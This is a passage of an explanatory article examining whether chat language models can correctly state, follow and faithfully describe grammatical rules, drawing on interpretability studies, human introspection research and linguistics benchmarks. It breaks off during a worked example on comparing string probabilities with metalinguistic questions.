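# Can language models explain the rules they apply? Explanation, behaviour and computation in chat models

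## What does it mean for a language model to explain a rule it applies?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude write grammatical English and solve physics problems. They also state rules when a user asks why a sentence is grammatical or why a thrown ball lands where it does. A rule here is a general statement that determines what is correct, or what will happen, across many cases, such as subject-verb agreement or force equals mass times acceleration. A model that both follows a rule and states it appears to be explaining itself. Whether it is depends on what "explaining" means, and linguists, psychologists and computer scientists have used the word in different ways.

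### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the pieces "un", "believ" and "able" as an example. Given any sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) uses the example "The capital of Germany is", after which a good model gives "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still.

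One run of the network, from the input text to this list of probabilities, is a forward pass. Along the way the network computes a great many intermediate numbers, its activations, which depend on the text and on the model's weights, the parameters that training has set. To write a sentence, the software draws one token from the list, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same numbers also yield a probability for a whole string of text, by multiplication:

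P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

This string probability lets a researcher find out which of two sentences a model favours without asking it anything.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, adjusting its weights so that it predicts the next token better. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the continuation may be an answer or more questions. Developers then turn the base model into a chat model by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights through further training on dialogue and on following instructions. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes the other parts of a chat system, which are a prompt that sets the model up as a helpful assistant and software that manages the turns between model and user.

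A chat model still produces its explanations one token at a time, like all its other text. Suppose it writes "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the user asks why it wrote "are". The model produced the verb in a single forward pass, and it produces the explanation in perhaps fifty later passes, each of which takes the conversation so far as input.

### Three questions about one sentence

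In the textbook account, an English verb agrees in number with the head noun of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the subject is "the keys to the cabinet" and its head is the plural noun "keys", so the verb is "are". The noun "cabinet" is next to the verb, but it belongs to a phrase that modifies "keys", so its number does not affect the verb.

When a chat model gives this account, the explanation is correct if the account is true of English, which we can check in a grammar book without examining the model. There is a behaviour match if the model's own choices of verb agree with the stated rule across the sentences the rule covers, and a mechanism match if the account describes the internal computation that produced "are". People often confuse these, partly because a "why" question can be a request for a justification, as in "Why is it 'are'?", or for a cause, as in "Why did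 you write 'are'?", and "because the subject is plural" sounds like a good answer to both.

Of the two questions about the model, the one about behaviour is easier to study. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested pythia-1b, a small research model that only predicts text, on minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect. In one pair, the sentences begin "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The model passes only if it gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after the singular subject and a lower one after the plural subject. At the end of training, it passed 94.8% of 192 pairs. The average gap between the log probabilities of the right and wrong verbs was 3.48. If these are natural logarithms, the right verb was typically about thirty times as probable as the wrong one.

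The failures occur where the noun between the subject and the verb differs in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets". People make errors in the same place, an effect psycholinguists call agreement attraction. *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction* (2026) illustrates it with the ungrammatical "The key to the cabinets are rusty". So the textbook rule predicts most of what pythia-1b does but misses a systematic pattern in its errors. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) takes uneven errors of this kind as a hint that models rely on narrower patterns or surface heuristics instead of a general rule. That may be right, but linguists do not usually conclude from the human errors that English speakers lack the rule, and the errors alone do not settle whether the models have it.

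Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find the mechanism. Yao and colleagues reasoned that any mechanism for subject-verb agreement must register whether the subject is singular or plural, carry that information to the verb's position, and favour the matching verb form there. In the fully trained pythia-1b they found a small set of components that does roughly this. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, carries the number forward. Eight neurons at the verb's position then change the probabilities of the verb forms, some in favour of agreement and some against it.

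Two interventions support the description. When the researchers replaced the activations of these components with average values, the gap shrank from 3.48 to 0.76. When they swapped in the activations from the other sentence of the pair, the gap went to −2.29, so the model now favoured the verb that fitted the other sentence. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had already found a comparable arrangement in Google's Gemma 2B, where a signal for grammatical number that they extracted from English sentences flipped the model's choice of verb in Spanish ones.

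The textbook explanation matches this mechanism fairly well in outline, but less closely in detail. In both, the number of the subject noun decides the verb, despite the intervening noun "cabinet". But the ten neurons react to singular nouns about as they react to words that are not nouns, which suggests that the circuit detects plurals and treats the singular as a default, whereas the textbook rule treats neither number as the default. Yao and colleagues also say that the circuit is not the complete mechanism, since another attention head carries some of the signal. Anyone judging mechanism match therefore needs to specify how detailed a description they are judging.

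We also cannot infer a model's computation from its behaviour. Pythia-1b learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of its training and its accuracy changed little afterwards, yet the attention heads that contributed most to it early on were later replaced by a different head. The textbook rule would have described the behaviour about equally well at both points, but a description of the components would have become outdated. Differences between models can be larger. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, uses two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of them active only when subject and verb are adjacent, while another model, XLNet, uses a single mechanism throughout.

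All of these are base models, and nobody asked them to explain the verb forms they chose. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) extends the study of agreement to a model of 32 billion parameters, but that is also a base model. So for agreement, comparing a model's stated explanation with a known mechanism is still largely hypothetical.

Research papers define "faithfulness" in different ways, so two papers can disagree about whether models give faithful explanations and both be right. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, separate plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's decision process. Plausibility doesn't guarantee correctness, since a lay reader may find a false explanation convincing. Faithfulness in their sense is mechanism match.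 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs, which is behaviour match. This looser definition is practical because researchers can check predictions directly, whereas they have to assess the decision process through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results vary across tasks and models.

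### How an explanation can pass one test and fail another

The following cases are invented. Each pairs an explanation with a model's writing and with what goes on inside it.

| The explanation | What the model writes | What happens inside | Correct? | Behaviour match? | Mechanism match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The verb agrees with the head of the subject | "The keys to the cabinet is" | The nearest noun sets the verb | Yes | No | No |
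| The verb agrees with the nearest noun | "The keys to the cabinet is" | The nearest noun sets the verb | No | Yes | Yes |
| A single process makes every verb agree with the head of the subject | The right verb every time | One process handles adjacent subjects, another handles distant ones | Yes | Yes | No |
| The head noun sets the verb | Mostly the right verb, but now and then "The key to the cabinets are" | The head noun sets the verb unless a second process overrides it | Yes | Not always | In part |

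Chat models have defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them, like the model that recites the textbook rule and then writes "is". The model that cites the nearest noun gets the English rule wrong but correctly describes how it chose the verb. Herrewijnen and colleagues note more generally that a wrong answer can come with an explanation that faithfully reflects how the model reached it. They worry more about a persuasive explanation that hides the actual basis of an answer and leaves the user less able to catch a mistake.

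An explanation that correctly predicts a model's verbs but misdescribes how the model produces them is hard to detect, because no list of test sentences will reveal the error. Something similar has happened in arithmetic, where a model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits but computed the sum another way. An explanation can also match the model's mechanism without matching its behaviour, but only if it leaves out part of the computation, because a complete description would predict every answer, including the mistakes.

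For many purposes the mechanism does not matter. A learner of English who asks a chat model about subject-verb agreement wants the model to state the rule correctly, apply the rule as stated, and say where the rule stops applying. This ability may be called explanatory competence. British speakers, for example, often say "the team are", with a singular head noun and a plural verb, so a model that gives the textbook rule without mentioning such exceptions has explained less than it appears to. An engineer who wants to predict how the model will behave on untested sentences has more use for the mechanism.

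Some researchers think we should not expect mechanism match from a chat model. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that these models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, because they produce an explanation by the same kind of prediction as the answer, with no separate information about how the answer arose. This slightly overstates what follows from the models' design. Attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so the passes that produce an explanation could in principle draw on what the network computed when it produced the verb. But ordinary training on text does not require them to. Grammar books are full of sentences about plural subjects, and a model can produce another such sentence without using any information about its own earlier choice. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, allow for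 this when they suggest that a model may use an entirely different system for explicit questions about language than for normal text.

### Tacit knowledge and mistaken reports in people

Humans are an imperfect standard for comparison, because most of what speakers know about a language is tacit, meaning that it guides what they say but they cannot put it into words. English speakers pronounce the plural ending as "z" in "dogs" and as "s" in "cats". Quanta Magazine's *AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human Expert* uses this example to show that people follow rules of sound that nobody taught them. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, point out that five-year-olds form regular plurals without knowing the word "noun", and presumably without having the concept. The children's behaviour matches a rule that they cannot explain.

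Adults often do have an explanation, but it can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a classic psychology paper, describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

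In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later answered quick questions, such as naming a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of the target answers, here "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average across eight such cues. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide is the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Those statements may well have been true, but they were poor explanations of why the students had become more likely to say "Tide".

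Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who report on their own reasoning may be naming a plausible cause, based on a general theory of what causes what, rather than remembering how they reasoned. If the plausible cause is the real one, the report is accurate by luck rather than introspection. The best support for this is a study in which students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with certain descriptions removed. The descriptions made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact. Readers who had seen them said they did make a difference, and readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the reports based on first-hand experience were no more accurate than the guesses.

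This is not settled psychology. Nisbett and Wilson said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as evidence under suitable conditions, and Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treated their exchange with Nisbett and Wilson as typical of a polarised field. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed because it was enormously cited but no experimental programme carried it on.

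Even so, the human findings are a useful warning about chat models, and we should take it more seriously for them because of how they learn. A child learns to speak years before reading a grammar book, whereas a chat model's training text includes both ordinary sentences and grammar books. The model can therefore state the agreement rule correctly because the rule is in that text, just as it can name the capital of Germany, regardless of what it does with its own verbs.

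### How much does explanation matter?

Noam Chomsky, the founder of generative linguistics, and two co-authors made explanation central to their case against these systems in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023). They called the ingredients of explanation "the mark of true intelligence". In their example, "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen without the force of gravity. It therefore covers what could and could not happen, and names a cause. They held that machine learning stops at description and prediction, so its predictions will always be superficial.

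Chomsky and colleagues argued that programs such as ChatGPT may well misinterpret "John is too stubborn to talk to" because they cannot explain the rules of English syntax. The sentence means that others cannot talk to John. A program that relies on resemblance might compare it with "John ate", where an object is simply missing, and conclude that John will not talk to anyone. The essay does not report that anyone tried the sentence on ChatGPT. Experiments, notably by a group led by the linguist Gašper Beguš, have since challenged its broader claim that correct explanations of language cannot come from exposure to large amounts of text.

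The argument by Chomsky and colleagues also has an internal difficulty. They say that a child builds a grammar unconsciously, and that linguists then work to construct an explicit version of it. A child who understands "John is too stubborn to talk to" cannot say why it means what it means. The child must therefore avoid misreading the sentence because of something in the internal system that produces the child's understanding, rather than because of an explanation the child could state. On this reading, their demand on a language model concerns its mechanism, and a model could neither meet nor fail that demand by reciting a rule of syntax.

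In *Large language models have learned to use language*, the psychologist Lupyan (2025) argues that competence in a language doesn't depend on being able to explain it. He is responding to linguists of the same school, some of whom had counted it against language models that they failed to draw the tree diagram of a convoluted sentence in the style of Chomsky's later theory. Lupyan answers that his five-year-old uses language skilfully but can neither draw such a tree nor explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. "What counts is use!" he writes. Futrell and Mahowald agree. They consider explicit questions about grammar an interesting challenge for AI, but they don't think answering them correctly is necessary for having learned a grammar, since many people would fail too.

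The example of the child does establish that much, but it doesn't answer other objections. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) dismisses the models because they need vast amounts of data and learn in stages unlike a child's. A critic who wants a theory of the human mind can accept everything said about five-year-olds and still make that objection. The example also doesn't show that a model's explanations are trustworthy when it does offer them. If it is possible to use verbs competently without being able to explain them, then a model's skill with verbs is weak evidence that its account of them is accurate.

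Lupyan's own observations complicate the separation of use from explicit judgment. Base models assign lower probability to ungrammatical sentences but appear unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical when asked. In his preliminary tests, models seemed to gain the ability to separate grammaticality from meaning explicitly after fine-tuning on even a small set of instructions that contained no grammaticality judgments. Fine-tuning also turns a base model, which converses poorly, into a usable chat model. Lupyan leaves open whether the explicit ability contributes to language use or merely arises at the same time.

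## Can chat models explain grammar correctly?

A linguist can mark a chat model's explanation of a sentence much as she would mark a student's, by checking it against the language. But the model may have taken its analysis from a textbook in its training data. Explanations are also often only partly right, so she has to decide how precise they must be.

### Trees for new sentences

Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2025) wrote all the test material for *Large linguistic models* themselves to rule out textbook examples. They gave the same 120 problems to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o1 (the September 2024 preview), and to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Only o1 produces a chain of thought, or written reasoning, before it answers.

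Thirty of the problems were ambiguous sentences such as "Eliza wanted her cast out". Eliza may want a plaster cast removed, or she may want a woman expelled. Each model had to say whether the sentence was ambiguous and draw a syntactic tree for each reading. A syntactic tree is a diagram that groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In the first reading "her cast" forms a phrase, while in the second "her" stands alone and "cast out" is the verb.

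All four models correctly called the sentence ambiguous, but only o1 drew the two structures. GPT-4 explained the ambiguity incorrectly. It paraphrased the readings as Eliza wanting someone to be cast out and Eliza wanting to cast someone out, which are both about expulsion and leave out the plaster cast. Llama's paraphrases had the same fault. A correct verdict didn't require any analysis, because all 30 sentences in the set were ambiguous and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

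Another 30 sentences contained recursion, in which a phrase sits inside a phrase of the same type. The models had to recognise it, name its type, draw the tree and add a further layer. One sentence was "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". English allows clauses to nest like this, but people rarely write such sentences because they are hard to follow, so the models had probably seen few examples. o1 expanded the sentence to "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". This is barely readable but grammatical: Nietzsche admired a philosopher, the philosopher wrote the prose, and the prose expressed the worldview. When asked whether each sentence was recursive, o1 wrongly answered "no" three times, while the other three models made no mistakes. However, "yes" was again always the right answer, so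 their perfect scores are weak evidence that they can recognise recursion.

The last 30 sentences tested movement, a notion from Chomsky's school of syntax. In "When do you think she will arrive?", "when" asks about the arriving. In this analysis, it starts after "arrive" and moves to the front, and the tree should mark its original position with a "t", for "trace". o1's tree did this. GPT-4 added an extra phrase, "think she", to the end of its tree, and Llama scrambled the word order.

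Three linguistics graduate students independently marked every answer right or wrong, and an answer passed if at least two of them accepted it. They judged only the skill being tested, so a tree could pass despite other mistakes. o1 drew acceptable trees for 63% of the ambiguous sentences, 87% of the recursive ones and 93% of those with movement. The highest scores among the other models were 33%, about 36% and 27%, respectively.

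With only 30 sentences per task, o1's lead on ambiguity is the least certain. o1 clearly beat the other three models taken together (p = 0.007), but the separate comparisons with GPT-4 and Llama fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053 and 0.069). On recursion and movement, its lead in drawing trees holds up against each model separately. Beguš and colleagues speculate that the chain of thought explains o1's advantage, but a comparison of four models that differ in many other ways can't settle this.

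### From forty invented words to a rule

The remaining 30 problems concerned phonology, the way a language organises its sounds. For each one, the researchers made up a small language of 40 words in which certain sounds change under some condition, and asked for the rule. They put a space between the characters of each word after a pilot study showed that this helped, probably because each sound was then more likely to be a separate token.

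A rule of this kind has three parts: the sound that changes (the input), the sound it becomes (the output), and the neighbouring sounds or position that trigger the change (the environment). Linguists write it as A → B / C __ D, which means that A becomes B between C and D.

In one of the languages, some vowels are breathy, which means that extra air escapes between the vocal folds while they vibrate. Phoneticians mark this with two dots under the vowel. Quanta Magazine prints a few of the words, including θalp and ʃebre, whose vowels are all plain (θ is the "th" of "thin" and ʃ is the "sh" of "ship"). Two words made up for this example, zo̤ta and mige̤, fit the same pattern. The task is to find out why the o of zo̤ta and the e of mige̤ are breathy.

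The kind of vowel cannot determine whether it is breathy, because e is breathy in mige̤ and plain in ʃebre. Position in the word cannot either, because the breathy vowel is the first vowel in zo̤ta and the last in mige̤. The following sound is also ruled out, because the final e is breathy in mige̤ but plain in ʃebre, and nothing follows it in either word.

That leaves the preceding sound. The breathy vowels follow z and g, and the plain ones follow θ, ʃ, r, t and m. A consonant is voiced if the vocal folds vibrate while the speaker makes it, as they do for z, g, r and m. It is an obstruent if the speaker makes it by restricting the airflow, as for z, g, θ, ʃ and t. Voicing alone is not enough to make the next vowel breathy, because r and m don't do it, and being an obstruent is not enough, because θ, ʃ and t don't do it. Only z and g have both properties, so the rule is:

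vowel → breathy vowel / voiced obstruent __

The word ʃebre also shows that the obstruent must come directly before the vowel. Its b is a voiced obstruent, but an r separates it from the final e, which is plain. o1's answer, as Quanta Magazine reports it, includes this condition by requiring the vowel to be "immediately preceded by a consonant that is both voiced and an obstruent". The rule can be extended to new words, so a vowel after v, for example, should be breathy, and a vowel after l should be plain.

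o1 found the right environment in 19 of the 30 languages. None of the other models found it in more than four. On the input and output, GPT-4 and Llama did about as well as o1, at roughly 68%, but the prompt had already listed the sounds to look at, so most of the work lay in the environment.

The wrong answers contained different kinds of errors. In another of the languages, fricatives (hissing sounds such as f and z) double between vowels, as in "affo" and "pozzija". o1 gave this rule correctly. Llama's rule doubled the listed consonants before any vowel, although the data include "hao", which has a single h before a vowel. GPT-4's rule limited the doubling to fricatives before unstressed vowels, but the data don't show where the stress falls. GPT-3.5 missed the doubling and listed seven unrelated changes. For one of these, its symbols put the change at the end of a word, while its written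 explanation put it at the beginning.

No textbook contains the answers to these problems, because the researchers invented the languages. A model that gets a rule right must have worked something out from the forty words. Some of the rules are also very rare in real languages. Many languages, including German, make voiced obstruents voiceless at the end of a word. One of the invented languages does the reverse, and o1 got the rule right, which it could not have done by simply naming the familiar process. It still drew on its training text for the notation, terms such as "obstruent" and a general sense of what phonological rules look like. Beguš and colleagues have published the problems and expect them to be useful only until developers train new models on them.

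Pohl, writing for UC Berkeley, quotes Beguš as saying that such models "can reflect on how language is organized". The phonology results support this if "reflect" means analysing data the models are given. But linguists often study their native language by consulting their own sense of what sounds right, and a model has no such sense of an invented language. The paper leaves open whether models can ever analyse their own grammar in the way linguists do.

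### Marks from an olympiad jury

The models that Beguš and colleagues tested are now old. In the summer of 2026, the jury of the International Linguistics Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, assessed some much newer ones. Contestants get a small amount of data from languages they have probably never encountered. They have to work out the rules, use them to translate or fill in gaps, and explain them. That year, 255 students from 46 countries had six hours for five problems.

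In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave the same five problems to language models. The problems were unpublished, but the languages are real, so a model might have read about those languages. To check for this, the researchers removed each language's name and background from the problem and tested seven models again. The average score fell slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Only the problem on Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, became reliably harder, with scores falling by about six points out of 100. The language's name gives away part of an answer, because "dnye" means "language".

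Members of the jury then marked solutions from five systems with the scheme they had used for the students, which gives points for the answers and, separately, for each main rule in the explanation. At least two jurors marked each solution without knowing which model had written it, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

| System | Jury score (out of 100) | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
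| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Four mid-sized open models, best answer to each task | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| arvindcr4, winner of a public competition for small models | 5.9 | 19.8 |
| cabanosss, 11th in the same competition | 2.5 | 14.6 |

The lowest-scoring gold medallist had 70.0 points and the lowest-scoring silver medallist had 58.4. Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth. The open models did badly even though the researchers used the official solutions to pick the best of their four answers to each task, which nobody could do in practice. The two competition entries had to run on a single modest graphics chip within 30 minutes, and both would have ranked in the bottom 5% of contestants. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol had an automatic score of 52.2, just behind Gemini, but the jury did not mark it.

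The automatic score covers only the final answers. It combines the share of exactly correct answers with a measure of how many character sequences each answer shares with the official one. A wrong word with some of the right letters therefore earns credit, and a word copied from the question may too. This helps explain why the weak systems scored 12 to 14 points higher with the software than with the jury. The two strong systems scored about four points higher with the jury. Sánchez and colleagues attribute this to the systems' explanations, because a correct analysis in prose earns points from jurors but not from the software. That is plausible, but the jury also made harder questions worth more points, and the automatic score did not. The total of 79.5 does not measure how well Claude states rules, because it combines marks for explanations with marks for answers.

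### What a well-stated rule looks like

The jurors' comments are more informative about the explanations than their scores are. The jurors complained that the models often gave an example instead of a rule. In the problem on Iquito, a language of Peru, a model might present one verb in the past tense and one in the future without stating the suffix that marks each tense. The olympiad gives no points for this, because the reader still has to work out which part of the verb shows the tense.

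The jurors also found the explanations too long. Models often narrated every step they took to reach the answer, which the olympiad explicitly tells students not to do. The prompt may be partly to blame, because it asked for "an explanation of how you arrived at" the answer, while the marking scheme rewards a statement about the language. But the prompt also asked for a summary of the analysis and warned against lengthy narration.

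The jurors had a smaller complaint about the word "typically". The arvindcr4 system wrote that in Iquito the verb "typically comes after the subject", although in the data it always does. The hedge makes the rule less useful, because a reader who has to translate a new sentence doesn't know whether to follow it. The jurors noticed this only in the weaker systems. Hedges are right for rules that have exceptions, but a good explanation also names the exceptions.

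The rule for breathy vowels shows how these faults differ. The statements below are all invented, and each is related to the correct rule.

| Statement | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| In zo̤ta, the o is breathy because of the z. | It is an example, and says nothing about vowels after other consonants. |
| Vowels become breathy after z and g. | It fits the words but lists sounds, so it misses b and v, which belong to the same class. |
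| Vowels become breathy after voiced consonants. | It is too broad, since the e after the r of ʃebre is plain. |
| Vowels typically become breathy after voiced obstruents. | It suggests exceptions, and the data contain none. |
| Vowels become breathy after all consonants, then turn plain again after θ, ʃ, t, r and m. | It fits the words, but only with a repair that the simpler rule doesn't need. |

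Even the strongest models committed some of these faults. None of them isolated the element "-a-" that appears in non-recent past verbs in Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea, although some students did. Gemini cut one Komnzo verb stem in the wrong place, then invented a sound change to make its analysis fit. Claude and Gemini also used technical terms such as "iambic feet", but didn't always apply them consistently or complete the analysis they belong to. Students can use everyday school vocabulary such as "suffix" without being at a disadvantage.

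A good explanation also has to be consistent across questions. In its answers to the early questions on Yélî Dnye, Gemini claimed that the language forms its nouns for objects by doubling colour words. When a later question asked directly how the colour terms are formed, it correctly answered that some come from doubling and others from a comparison. The comparison with students is not quite fair here, because the researchers prompted the models separately for each question, while a student sees the whole problem at once. But a user who asks a chat model about grammar in separate conversations may likewise get explanations that contradict each other.

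Asking for new forms is a practical way to test whether a rule is precise enough. For the top ten competition entries, translating from Komnzo into English was the easiest task in the contest, but none produced a correct translation from English into Komnzo. Someone can often guess what a verb means from a few recognisable parts, but to build the verb they need every part in the right order.

Models and students also tended to have trouble with the same rules. Across the five marking schemes, the share of systems that earned each explanation point correlated with the share of students who earned it (0.57, where 1 would mean an identical ranking). This figure is rough because it covers only five systems, but it suggests that some rules are harder to find than others.

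### Languages with little written about them

Olympiad problems supply all the data a solver needs, but a user who asks a chat model about Navajo verbs usually supplies none, so the answer depends on what the model retained from training. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, tested such knowledge with the World Atlas of Language Structures. Linguists have recorded up to 192 features of sound, grammar and vocabulary in this database for each of 2,660 languages, though most entries have gaps.

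The researchers turned each feature into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language has one word for both "hand" and "arm", or how many consonants it has. They told the model to choose an option without explaining its choice. The test measures the knowledge that a correct explanation would need, so a model could pass it and still explain badly.

Averaged over the features, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 36.7% of questions correctly, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B 26.5% and Google's Gemma-3-27B 24.6%. Random guessing would score 23.4%. Gemma was only 1.2 percentage points above that, although Arčon and colleagues describe all three models as well above chance. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would score 53.9%, so a person who knew only which features are common worldwide would have beaten all three models.

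The shortfall varied widely by area. On nominal categories, such as number and gender, GPT-4o's accuracy was only 3% below what it would have achieved by giving the most common answers. It was 14% below on morphology (the structure of words), 47% below on the syntax of noun phrases and 59% below on sign languages, although the atlas has just two questions about sign languages. In raw accuracy, all the models did best on vocabulary and on verbal categories such as tense, while phonology was among their worst areas. GPT-4o tended to do better in areas that get more Google hits, which suggests that online writing about a topic helps. Llama showed no such pattern.

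Differences between languages were even larger. In a balanced sample of 100 languages, GPT-4o correctly answered 69.8% of the questions about English and 70.2% of those about Hebrew, but only 27.8% of those about Imonda, a language of Papua New Guinea, and 25.4% of those about Maricopa, a language of Arizona. Arčon and colleagues also sorted the languages into six levels by the amount of digital text and annotated data available. In the same sample, accuracy rose with the level for every model, with correlations of 0.73 for GPT-4o, 0.71 for Llama and 0.60 for Gemma. The size of a language's Wikipedia was the best single predictor of accuracy, and language family was the worst.

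The low overall scores thus mainly reflect performance on small languages, since more than 2,000 of the languages in the atlas belong to the lowest of the six levels. But GPT-4o also missed 30% of the questions about English. Some of those misses may come from the atlas's categories. A trained linguist could misjudge whether English has an "average" or a "moderately large" number of consonants without checking where the atlas draws the line.

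All three models date from 2024 or early 2025. Sánchez and colleagues asked newer models a much smaller set of four-option questions about the five olympiad languages. GPT 5.6 Sol answered 91% of the questions about background facts, such as where people speak the language or whether it has tones, and picked the real word over three decoys 75% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85% and 53%. So newer models know something about very small languages, though these questions barely test grammar. Claude knew less than GPT 5.6 Sol but solved far more of the olympiad problems. Across nine models, this knowledge correlated modestly with olympiad scores (0.38). Remembering facts about a language and working out its rules from data seem to be largely separate abilities, and a user who supplies example sentences may get a better explanation than one who only names the language.

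### Applying a grammar from its description

The ability to explain grammar also includes the ability to apply a rule as stated. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (Taguchi and Sproat, 2026) tested this with constructed languages, whose grammar the researchers choose. The model receives the rules and has to rearrange English sentences to fit them. In a language with verb-subject-object order, "the cat caught the fish" should become "caught the cat the fish". The model also has to add labels for features such as case, number and tense.

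Taguchi and Sproat wrote nine grammars. Eight borrow features from real languages, including Arabic, Fijian, Turkish and Welsh, and one, which they call "hard", combines features that rarely occur together. One of them, a trained linguist, prepared correct versions of 45 sentences for each grammar. The models applied the rules one at a time because they had done poorly in early trials when given the whole grammar at once. The error score averages mistakes in word order and mistakes in the labels, so lower is better.

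With a final review stage, in which the model saw a summary of the grammar and four worked examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest average error, at 14.7. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed at 21.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 25.2 and GPT-5 at 34.8. Two smaller models did much worse, GPT-5-mini at 54.4 and GPT-4o-mini at 68.1. For "The children played in the park" in the hard language, GPT-4o-mini wrote "park the in played children the" and left out all the labels.

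Without the review stage, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error was 54.2. This could mean that it understood the rules much better from examples than from descriptions, but some of the improvement may also come from learning the expected format. In the one sentence that Taguchi and Sproat print, Gemini already had the children, the park and the verb in the right order before the review. However, it had written some labels in lower case or spelled them out in full, and the scoring counts capitalised abbreviations.

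Word order had an effect that a format cannot easily explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini made no ordering mistakes in the grammars based on Arabic and Welsh, which put the verb first and the subject second, a fairly common pattern. They made more mistakes with rare patterns, such as those that put the object first. Taguchi and Sproat point out that a rare order is in principle no harder to produce than a common one for anyone who knows what a subject, a verb and an object are. The correlation is weak (0.29), and each result comes from a single run. But it fits the results from the atlas, because the models again did worse on kinds of grammar that are rare in their training text, even though this time the prompt had told them the rule.

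## Do models' answers about grammar match the way they treat sentences?

The linguists and jurors who marked the models' explanations checked them against the language being described. To check them against a model's own behaviour, we also need to know how the model treats sentences when it isn't being asked about them. In most of the relevant experiments, the model is asked only which of two sentences is grammatical, not why. If its answers don't match its own choice of verbs, its explanations are unlikely to match that choice either.

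### Two ways to ask about a minimal pair

A researcher can compare the string probabilities that a model assigns to "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and to the same sentence with "is". Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model a metalinguistic question, a question about language itself, such as "Which sentence is grammatically correct?"

Suppose the model gives the sentence with "are" a natural log probability of −31.2 and the sentence with "is" −34.0. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The difference is −31.2 − (−34.0) = 2.8, so the model is about 16 times as likely to write the grammatical sentence as the ungrammatical one.

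For the metalinguistic question, the researcher numbers the sentences and compares the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. When the grammatical sentence comes first, the model might give "1" a log probability of −0.3 and "2" one of −1.5, a gap of 1.2 in favour of "are". When the order is reversed, the right answer is "2", but the model might give it −0.9 and "1" −0.6, a gap of −0.3. It would then get the reversed version wrong, perhaps because it favours "1" regardless of the sentences. Averaging the two gaps cancels that bias and leaves (1.2 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.45, a weak preference for "are".

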